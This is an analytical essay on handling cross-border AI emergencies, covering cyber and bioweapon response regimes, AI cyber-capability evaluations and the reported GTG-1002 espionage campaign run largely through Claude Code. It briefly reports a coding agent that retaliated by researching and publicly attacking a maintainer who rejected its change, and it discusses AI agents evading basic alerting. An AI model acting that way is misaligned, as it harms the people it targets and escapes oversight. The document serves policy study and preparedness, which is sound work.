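# Emergency response to AI incidents that cross borders

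## What counts as a cross-border AI emergency, and the steps of a response

When an AI system has caused serious harm or is about to, emergency response means finding out what is happening, stopping it, helping the people affected and repairing the damage. The response becomes international when the cause, the harm or the remedy lies in more than one country. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. Customers worldwide use those models over the internet, and the computers that run them may be in a third country. A hospital may therefore be harmed by a system that only a foreign company can switch off. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, even the company that released it cannot switch it off.

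States have rules for cross-border emergencies in other fields, but there is no equivalent treaty for AI. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require governments to report certain diseases, and a 1986 convention requires them to give early notice of nuclear accidents that may affect their neighbours.

### Incident, emergency and crisis

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. An AI emergency is an incident so severe or so fast that ordinary procedures cannot contain it and someone has to take exceptional measures. In a crisis, the harm disrupts how a society functions and may exceed its ability to cope. For example, if a flaw in an AI tool exposes a hospital's records, that is an incident. It becomes an emergency if attackers use the flaw to shut down hospital networks faster than technicians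 can restore them, and a crisis if a region's hospitals stay closed for weeks and the government has to ask its neighbours for beds.

According to Gomez, Harré and colleagues in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Nguyen's *What is an artificial intelligence crisis and what does it mean to prepare for one?* (2025) distinguishes the same three terms and proposes crisis preparedness as a policy goal. The closest thing to an official vocabulary is in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Its definition of an incident, reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, covers injury to people, violations of rights, harm to property, communities or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking, whose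 failure endangers a society). The OECD classifies potential harms separately, as "hazards". Its closest term to a crisis is "AI disaster", which the British trade association techUK summarises as a serious incident that may test or exceed a society's capacity to cope using its own resources.

Experts still disagree about what should count. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) records three disputes from a closed session in London in December 2025, attended by 36 experts from 12 countries. Participants differed on whether to count near misses or only proven harm, whether to include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended alongside accidents and malfunctions, and whether to include slow, diffuse effects such as mass job losses. I think emergency response has to cover near misses, since a team that waits for confirmed harm starts late. The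 slow effects matter too, but nobody can contain them within days.

The label given to an event decides who acts. An incident is handled by the companies involved and the technical teams that deal with such events every week. An emergency brings in ministers and legal powers that they may not use on an ordinary day. A crisis involves heads of government and usually other states. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study of past crises for the London institute Chatham House, similarly concludes that framing determines whether people see an isolated failure or a threat that needs an exceptional response.

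Governments classify AI differently. China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an opinion piece in Open Forum. The United Kingdom's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds slowly. As a result, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the only remaining way to prepare for a sudden AI emergency is the government's periodic test of its own response capabilities, and no body is responsible for working out which capabilities AI would demand across departments.

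### Three origins

The most familiar cause of these emergencies is deliberate misuse by criminals or states. Attackers in one country rent a model from a developer in another and use it against victims in several more. In one of Gomez and colleagues' ten test incidents, a Chinese-linked group known as GTG-1002 used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in multiple countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, so the states under attack depended at least partly on a foreign company to notice and stop the attacks.

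An AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself to complete a task, can also go beyond its instructions. The people and systems it reaches over the internet may be in other countries, and it may be hard to tell whose agent it is. In a minor example from the same set, a coding agent proposed a change to shared software, and when the software's volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent researched him and publicly attacked him. Nobody identified the operator or the underlying model, so if the harm had been serious, no government would have known which other government to contact.

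The third origin is an ordinary failure of a model that many services depend on. A faulty update or an outage at one provider affects all its customers at once, wherever they are. The best precedent is from July 2024, when a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world, though no AI model was involved. A widely used AI model could fail similarly, and wrong answers are harder to notice than a crashed computer.

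An attack, a runaway agent and a bad update can all look like an ordinary outage for the first few hours, so responders will often not know at first which they face. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their tests for passing an incident up to an international level, reasoning that responders can rarely establish it early. The health regulations also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

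### Who can act, and in what order

Six kinds of actor hold most of the practical powers. These powers vary by country, so the table shows what each actor can usually do. A computer emergency response team (CERT) is the national or sector body that handles cyber incidents.

| Actor | What it can do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cut off a user, restrict or withdraw a closed model, search its own logs | Cannot recall an open-weight model or stolen copies |
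| Cloud provider | Suspend accounts and shut down rented machines | Its own data centres |
| Infrastructure operator | Isolate its network, switch to manual operation | Cannot touch the source of the attack or fault |
| CERT | Warn others, share technical evidence, coordinate with foreign CERTs | Usually advises private firms and cannot command them |
| Health authority | Trace and isolate cases, release medicines, alert the World Health Organization | No power over the AI system |
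| Head of government | Invoke emergency powers, call a foreign counterpart | National territory |

A response starts when somebody detects the problem, and for most types of AI incident the developer sees the warning signs first. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". Developers can see a dangerous request but not what happens afterwards, while the people who could judge the harm never see the request. But it was intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors who uncovered a cluster of influence campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence, which pooled data from every AI developer would not have revealed. A grid operator or a hospital may also notice the damage first, without knowing that AI played a part.

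The next step is notification, in which the developer or operator tells its own government and that government tells others. CERTs already exchange warnings with one another, and health authorities report to the World Health Organization. For smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, they report as soon as one case appears. Neither route obviously applies to a model that has begun to misbehave when there is no cyberattack or outbreak yet to report.

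Someone must also declare an emergency, because the declaration allows the use of exceptional powers and settles who is in charge. Within a country, the head of government or a minister does this. Internationally, the World Health Organization can declare an emergency for disease, but no one has that role for AI. The UN General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, but the panel's task is to assess evidence.

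Containment means stopping the incident from spreading or continuing. The developer withdraws access to the model, the cloud provider shuts down machines, and the operator cuts its network off from the outside. This is harder when lives depend on the service. In critical infrastructure, according to the security survey *SoK* (2026), responders have to quarantine the faulty system while preserving evidence, keeping the service going (by hand if necessary) and working with the vendor. These aims conflict. Wiping a compromised system may be the quickest way to stop it, but then nobody can find out what it did. In a biological emergency, the health authority handles containment, and withdrawing the model may achieve very little because the person who wanted the information already has it.

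Assistance goes to countries that cannot cope alone. A CERT can lend analysts, a health authority can send medicines, and a developer can make its engineers available to a government that has none who know the model. When the harm falls on a poorer country and the experts are in California or Hangzhou, this step may matter most to the victims.

Attribution means finding out who or what caused the incident and whether anyone intended it. It usually begins early in the response but takes a long time to finish. The developer and the cloud provider hold much of the evidence, CERTs and intelligence services interpret it, and heads of government decide whether to accuse anyone publicly. Contracts often make attribution harder. The Future Society describes how confidentiality clauses stop developers and the firms that deploy their models from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly claim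 the fault lay elsewhere.

Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers: containing the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring the state of society. The developer and the operator can do the technical part, but a health authority, for example, may need months to clear a backlog of patients. Some damage is permanent, as when a thief copies a model's parameters.

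Finally, the people involved have to learn from what happened. The model AI policy writers cite most readily is aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame. After an AI incident, the developer, the operator and the CERT would each have part of the information, and a useful review needs all of them to share it.

The steps are listed in this order for convenience, but they may happen in a different one. Containment may have to start before anyone has declared an emergency, and a government may need a provisional attribution before it knows which company to call.

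### Prevention, reports and response

Prevention happens before an incident and includes testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding their parameters against theft, and refusing certain requests. Response planning assumes that some of these measures will fail. One reason to expect failures, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), is that models can show unexpected abilities after release, when the audits are over. In practice, prevention and response overlap. The recommendations in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Corporation report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), include two preventive measures, better protection of model parameters and a stronger safety culture.

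California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI incident reports. The Future Society, which campaigns for emergency planning, objects that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. A report leads to a response only if the official who receives it understands it, has the legal power to act and knows whom to call.

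Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify the capabilities a government would need to respond to an AI emergency. They describe each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They listed 65, to be tested against 28 scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI and seizures of power. In a pilot they rated 13 capabilities. For all but one, they judged that in most cases a competent government could not improvise the capability in the time available. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so the whole response would fail if any one of them were missing. Existing institutions could handle more of the cyber and biological cases.

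Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other states ranked near the top when a small research team asked which capabilities help without backfiring. But when the team counted only measures that change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system. The team made these ratings itself, with at most two for each capability, and treats the numbers as tentative, as I would. The pattern is still plausible, because meetings are useful in nearly every emergency but rarely stop whatever is causing the damage.

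A working plan should produce evidence that outsiders can check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national capacities, looks for an emergency procedure that covers AI, explicit arrangements between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, reviews after incidents, and records that someone verified the repairs. A country with a strict reporting law could still lack all of these.

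### Four positions and four questions

Proposals for how governments should prepare for a cross-border AI emergency fall into four groups. The first would have each country start by building its own reporting duties and emergency plans. The second gives priority to a direct channel between the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. The third calls for a United Nations mechanism or a treaty, so that states settle the rules before a crisis. The fourth would rather extend existing bodies and allied networks. Chatham House, for example, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could expand its crisis arrangements to cover shocks involving AI without waiting for a treaty. The groups disagree about which incidents should trigger an international response, whether governments would learn of an incident and its cause in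 time, who can stop a system that is causing harm abroad, and whether states would share information and help each other in an emergency.

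## How a cyberattack on infrastructure carried out with AI would be handled today

If attackers used AI agents to shut down a power network today, most responders would follow procedures written for ordinary cyberattacks. Governments have spent decades building those procedures, which work reasonably well for connecting a victim with its own government and that government with its neighbours. But hardly any of them give a role to the developer of the model behind the agents, even though the developer may be the only party able to see the whole attack.

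### From the operator to the United Nations

The operator of the power network acts first, because it owns the equipment and can disconnect it. In the EU, it must report significant incidents under *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2, which mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy and health. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, indicating, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. A fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity and any available technical traces of the intrusion, is due within 72 hours. Both deadlines run from when the operator becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after the attackers got in. A final report, including the likely root cause, is due within a month of the fuller notification.

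The reports normally go to the national CERT, which EU law calls a computer security incident response team. The CERT must reply without undue delay, if possible within 24 hours, and advise on limiting the damage if the operator asks. It can also analyse evidence and warn other organisations, but the operator still runs its own network.

CERTs have their own international networks. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990, is a worldwide association of teams from governments, companies and universities. APCERT links teams in the Asia-Pacific region, including those of China, Japan and Australia, and holds a yearly drill. These networks can be quick because technicians who know one another can talk without waiting for their ministries. But members choose what to share, and neither network can order a member or an AI developer to act.

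The EU has also set up two formal networks for its members. In the CSIRTs network, national incident response teams exchange information and can agree on a joint response when one of them asks. EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, brings together the national authorities that manage cyber crises. It deals with large-scale incidents, which the EU defines as those that exceed one member state's capacity to respond or have a significant impact on at least two. EU-CyCLONe assesses the consequences, proposes measures and supports decisions by political leaders. It cannot give orders to companies, and countries outside the EU are not members.

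Police use a separate channel, the 24/7 network under the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe cybercrime treaty that countries outside Europe can also join. The convention had 82 parties at the end of June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026). Every party has to join the network, according to Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2022). The Council of Europe's list of network members includes the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, but not China, Russia or India.

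An investigator can use the 24/7 Network at any hour to ask a foreign counterpart to preserve electronic data before somebody deletes it. The network exists to help with criminal investigations and is staffed accordingly. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) lists 68 contact points in police forces and three in cybersecurity bodies. A police officer who receives a request may be able to secure the evidence, but will probably have to find someone else to stop the attack.

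Efforts to widen police cooperation are moving slowly. A protocol to the Budapest Convention, open for signature since May 2022, would strengthen cooperation with private companies, but Costa Rica was only the fourth state to ratify it, in the second quarter of 2026. The United Nations' own convention against cybercrime was signed by 72 states when it opened for signature in Hanoi, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. It takes effect only 90 days after the 40th ratification.

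The widest channel for governments to talk to each other directly is a UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents, including those affecting critical infrastructure. The directory opened in May 2024, and more than 120 countries have named contacts, according to *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UN officials test the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). The contacts held their first simulation exercise in March 2025. Governments use the directory voluntarily and have not yet agreed on a standard form for messages.

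The directory is for states only. During the negotiations, some governments proposed contact points for the private sector, but Dominioni records that others, including China and the United States, were wary. A government that urgently needs to reach an American or Chinese developer will therefore not find it in the directory.

According to a United Nations transcript, Vanuatu told a meeting on the directory that small administrations like its own run all these channels through the same handful of officials. It asked for clear guidance on what each channel is for. Those officials might spend the first hours of an emergency working out whom to contact.

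### A constructed example: power in one country, hospitals in another

In this hypothetical case, criminals rent access to a model from a developer in country C and use it to build agents that disrupt a power distributor in country A and several hospitals in country B. A and B are EU members. C is not, but it has joined the Budapest Convention and the UN directory. Hours are counted from the first sign of trouble.

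| Hour | What happens | Who must tell whom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small faults appear on the distributor's network in A | Nobody yet |
| 2 | Computers slow down at the hospitals in B | Nobody yet |
| 4 | The faults spread and 200,000 homes lose power | The distributor must warn A's CERT by hour 28 |
| 6 | The hospitals lose their patient records and divert ambulances | The hospitals must warn B's CERT by hour 30 |
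| 10 | Both CERTs have received warnings and find matching traces | A and B must inform each other and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without undue delay |
| 14 | EU-CyCLONe meets, since the attack has badly affected two member states | National crisis authorities exchange information with one another and the European Commission |
| 20 | Analysts trace the agents to accounts with the developer in C | **No rule in this chain** makes A or B tell the developer or C's government, or makes the developer or C's government tell A or B |
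| 76–78 | The fuller notifications fall due | The distributor and the hospitals report to their own CERTs |
| About a month later | The final reports fall due | As above |

I have assumed that everyone works quickly. The distributor could legally wait until hour 28 to send its early warning, and A's CERT might then take until hour 52 to reply. Finding the developer within a day is also optimistic, since the agents' activity may show little about which model they run on.

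The developer has no duty to report the attack under NIS2, because the duty covers incidents that have a significant impact on an organisation's own services. In this example the developer's service is working normally, and the attackers are paying customers. Some developers also sell cloud computing, which NIS2 covers, and a foreign cloud provider must name a representative in the EU. A and B could write to that representative, but the developer would still have no disruption of its own to report. AI-specific laws may require the developer to inform a regulator, but the cyber chain does not connect that regulator to A's CERT.

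At hour 20, A and B need somebody in C to stop the agents and somebody to preserve the developer's records. Under NIS2, their CERTs "may" cooperate with teams outside the EU, so A's CERT can call C's, which can pass the message on but usually cannot order the developer to do anything. Diplomats can use the UN directory, but a contact there can meet the test's standard by confirming receipt within 24 hours, without acting on the attack.

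The police route is better for obtaining the records. A's contact point can ask C's to have them preserved, and A can then formally request legal assistance to obtain them as evidence. If the developer were Chinese, this route would not exist, because China is not a party to the convention.

A's CERT could also write directly to the developer's security team. This is probably the fastest option if the developer can tell a real CERT from an impostor and is willing to act on a foreign request.

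Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, a commentary on the sexualised images that xAI's chatbot generated from December 2025, argues that governments lack rapid diplomatic channels for harms from AI unless those harms fall into an existing category such as cybercrime. The power-and-hospital case counts as cybercrime, so it is one of the easier cases to handle.

### Speed, many targets and the developer's logs

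People have attacked power networks and hospitals for years without AI. AI agents could do more of the work themselves, letting attackers move faster and hit more places at once. The most useful public tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

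In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

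OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the May figure was 3 of 10. I wouldn't read much into a difference of one with so few runs. It matters more for emergency planning that within weeks two companies had models that could do this, so responders cannot assume they will know which developer to call.

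AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is closer to the infrastructure case. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

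AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a new, faster trend. Emergency plans take years to negotiate, so even at the slower rate, a plan written around today's models would be out of date by the time it was ready.

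Even an attacker working at human speed could complete all 32 steps within the 24 hours that NIS2 allows for the first warning, and that period starts only when the victim notices the attack. In an exercise on a copy of its own systems, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the AI agents' activity as a security event. AISI also had more advanced monitoring, so the result mainly concerns organisations that rely on basic products.

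The tests are much weaker evidence about well-defended infrastructure. The AI Security Institute (AISI) started the models inside the network, so they did not have to break in. The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI says it cannot tell from the April results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A real power distributor also has engineers who can isolate equipment or operate it by hand, and a test without defenders cannot measure their effect.

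*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports one argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the longer term, because attackers need time to adopt new tools and defenders may have prevented some attacks. However, AISI found that the models' results were still improving when they reached the computing budget it had set, so a better-funded attacker might get more out of them.

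I think the tests justify preparing for simultaneous attacks on poorly protected organisations, which probably include some hospitals and small utilities. They do not show that an agent could black out a country with a well-defended grid.

GTG-1002's espionage campaign with Claude Code is the best real example of an AI-enabled cyberattack on many targets at once. The attackers tried to get into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, Claude's developer, estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of the company's findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

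Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published the case on 13 November, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies. The two months between detection and publication therefore don't measure how long it took to notify the victims.

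Each target could see only the intrusion into its own network. Anthropic could see activity against all of them because the attackers used its service, and it could cut off their accounts without asking a court or a foreign government. In the invented example, the developer in C might have seen the agents attacking the distributor and the hospitals before either CERT received a warning. But Anthropic decided for itself what to investigate and whom to tell, and another developer might be slower or keep quiet. The campaign was also espionage, in which attackers try to stay unnoticed and leave services running, so it did not test whether CERTs and ministers could handle a blackout.

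An attack on many countries at once would also make it harder for them to help each other. CERTs elsewhere can lend analysts if an attack hits two countries, but if it hits twenty, those analysts will be busy at home. Responders may then benefit more from one developer cutting off the attackers' access to its AI than from extra staff.

### How ready the United States is

If the victim were American, much of the response would depend on voluntary cooperation inside the country before anyone contacted another government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the national response but lacks clear authority to direct other government bodies in a crisis, according to *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary by a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Department of Energy, for example, oversees the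 power generation and transmission that hospitals, banks and telephone networks depend on. The agencies would meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which is meant to be an informal forum.

Private companies own and operate most American critical infrastructure. According to CSIS, they have no obligation to cooperate with the government except under some federal regulation, contracts and national emergency powers. Many also hold threat information that they have no incentive to share or are not allowed to share. Some of the industry groups through which companies exchange warnings have lost funding and now charge membership fees, which makes it harder for small operators to take part.

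The commentary proposes giving the lead agency more authority and setting up a physical operations centre. CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies and state and local governments would send representatives. They would work in one building because a large attack might disrupt the phones and networks they would otherwise use. The commentary also recommends more exercises with companies, building on Cyber Storm, which CISA runs every two years.

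I find the point about authority convincing, because a coordinator that cannot give instructions will lose time whenever two agencies disagree. The claim that the government handled recent smaller attacks poorly is harder to judge, because the commentary doesn't examine any of them in detail. The commentary also concentrates on American agencies and companies. An operations centre in Washington would help if both the victim and the developer were American. If the victims were abroad, their governments would need someone there to take their call and contact the developer, and the proposal doesn't assign anyone that job.

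## How AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would be handled today

If someone used an AI model to help make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, today's international response would begin only once people fell ill, a poison or radioactive material escaped, or a government alleged an attack. Health, disarmament and nuclear agencies have detailed procedures for those situations, some with deadlines of a few hours. None of these procedures starts with evidence from an AI developer's logs, although the first sign of the AI's role would probably appear there weeks or months earlier.

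### Biological weapons

A biological attack may look like a natural outbreak at first, so health authorities would handle it under the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text. Clinics have to report illness or death above expected levels, and national authorities have to assess urgent reports within 48 hours of receiving them.

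Officials assess the report with a decision tool in Annex 2 of the regulations. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza always goes to WHO, "irrespective of the context in which it occurs", according to WHO's *IHR Brief 2*. For everything else, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
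- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. If ten people in one city developed a severe lung infection that no laboratory could identify, the first two answers would probably be yes, so the government would have to notify WHO even if nobody yet knew whether the disease could spread across borders.

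The government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, through a national contact point that WHO can reach at any time. In Britain, the contact point drafts the notification with disease experts and needs the health department's approval within the same 24 hours, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. Together the two deadlines allow three days between the urgent report and the notification, and the infection may have spread for weeks before that.

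WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as journalists or foreign doctors. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply with what it knows. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share its information with other states. The Director-General can declare an international emergency even if the government objects, but must first consult the government for 48 hours and get advice from a committee of experts.

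Amendments to the International Health Regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for infectious diseases that threaten to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The United States rejected the amendments. According to HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from the American health department, they would let WHO order lockdowns. The text of the regulations doesn't support this, since it defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". Still, the United States has most of the leading AI developers, and it has not accepted the newest rules. It was already withdrawing from WHO when it rejected them.

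Health officials can stop an outbreak without knowing who caused it, but somebody eventually has to find out. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 2018 it had a handful of administrators, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had about 500 staff, according to UN News' *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons ‘laboratories’, UN forum hears* (2018). A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia unsuccessfully took accusations against the United States and Ukraine to the council in 2022, according to an article reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki.

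Governments have tried for decades to add a way of checking compliance to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). They abandoned talks on a binding protocol in 2001, and a working group has been negotiating a broader set of improvements since the last review conference in 2022. By August 2026, its members had formally agreed on 90.6% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), an observer's daily account. That figure overstates their progress, because any member can withdraw its agreement if the whole text fails, and the chairman had put the hardest disputes aside. The group works by consensus and has one week of meetings left, in December, before it reports to the next review conference in 2027.

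President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI-based system for verifying compliance with the convention, according to *The Invisible Inspectors*, a commentator's blog post on Malone News. At the August session, however, American negotiators questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

For now, the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism is the main way to investigate an alleged biological attack. Any UN member can report an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and the Secretary-General can then investigate using experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The Secretary-General has to assemble a new team for each case, and the team needs the host country's cooperation. In Syria in 2013, a team confirmed the use of chemical weapons but had no mandate to name the attacker.

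### Chemical weapons

The best-equipped body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which handles chemical attacks. Under Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that believes it has suffered a chemical attack can ask the OPCW for help. The Director-General immediately passes the request to members that have volunteered emergency aid, such as protective equipment, antidotes or medical teams, and opens an investigation within 24 hours. The investigation should produce a first report within another 72 hours. The Executive Council then has two days to meet and vote on further assistance.

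If victims cannot wait, the Director-General can send emergency help before the vote. The OPCW also has a Rapid Response and Assistance Mission, a team of specialists that it can send at a member's request after an attack by a terrorist group or other non-state actor.

Article X also lets a member ask for help before an attack, if another state's prohibited activities threaten it. This is the closest any procedure in this field comes to an early trigger. But this provision concerns threats from states, and a person who asks a chatbot for help with a poison is usually not acting for a state.

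### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Governments adopted two conventions in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to escape, from a reactor or certain other civilian or military activities and could affect people in another country. The government responsible must "forthwith" give the time, place and nature of the accident to the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Notification is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

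Under the second convention, on assistance, a country facing a radiological emergency can ask other members or the IAEA for help, wherever the emergency began. A member that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help, but it may refuse. The requesting country directs the work on its territory. The convention applies whatever the cause, so it would cover a bomb that scatters radioactive material as well as a reactor accident.

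The health and nuclear systems are also linked. If a hospital reports unexplained radiation injuries and the government notifies WHO, WHO must immediately inform the IAEA.

Nuclear agencies can get early warning from missing material, which health agencies mostly cannot. A nuclear bomb needs material that governments guard and count, and many governments voluntarily report losses and thefts to an IAEA database. An AI model can provide information but not the material, so a theft may alert the authorities even if the model's developer notices no misuse.

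### The months before an outbreak

In this invented example, a man in country A spends the winter asking a model how to obtain and grow a dangerous pathogen. The model's developer, in country C, notices in January and closes his account. The man continues with an open-weight model on his own computer, and in June people fall ill in country B.

B's clinics would report the illness, and the 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines would run from that report. The developer could have told C's police in January, and they could have told A's police, but no international agreement on health or weapons required either to do so.

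The health regulations do not easily cover the situation in January. They define an "event" broadly enough to include an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so if A's police found a live pathogen in the man's kitchen, A could probably notify WHO. But a government has to report events on its own territory, and C has only some conversations on a company's computers. C must also report, as far as practicable, certain risks it identifies abroad, but only those that show up in travellers, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods. The regulations also exclude law enforcement, which the case would mainly need in January, from their definition of a health measure.

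Some AI laws apply earlier. California requires large developers to report incidents that pose an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" within 24 hours, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A lawyer could argue that a man months away from success poses no imminent risk. Even if the developer reported him, California would have no treaty duty to tell A.

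### How much AI helps

An early alarm would be worthwhile only if AI gives people real help with such weapons. Researchers call the ability that AI adds "uplift", and the best public evidence about it concerns biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that resemble the main stages of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

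Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result, according to the trial team's own explanation, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial cannot rule out a modest one.

The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks, which they had not originally planned to do. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, though they estimated from their model that there was about an 85% chance it helped.

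People with AI got further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But their confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Results from written tests are much more worrying. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

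Laboratory work requires practice that no chatbot can supply, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. The next model won't improve users' manual skills, but it may give better advice, so the 2025 result could soon be out of date.

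Developers' own findings from 2026 point towards more uplift. In June, Anthropic warned in the system card, or safety test report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements can be right, because a model could save a skilled team months of work without enabling it to make something new.

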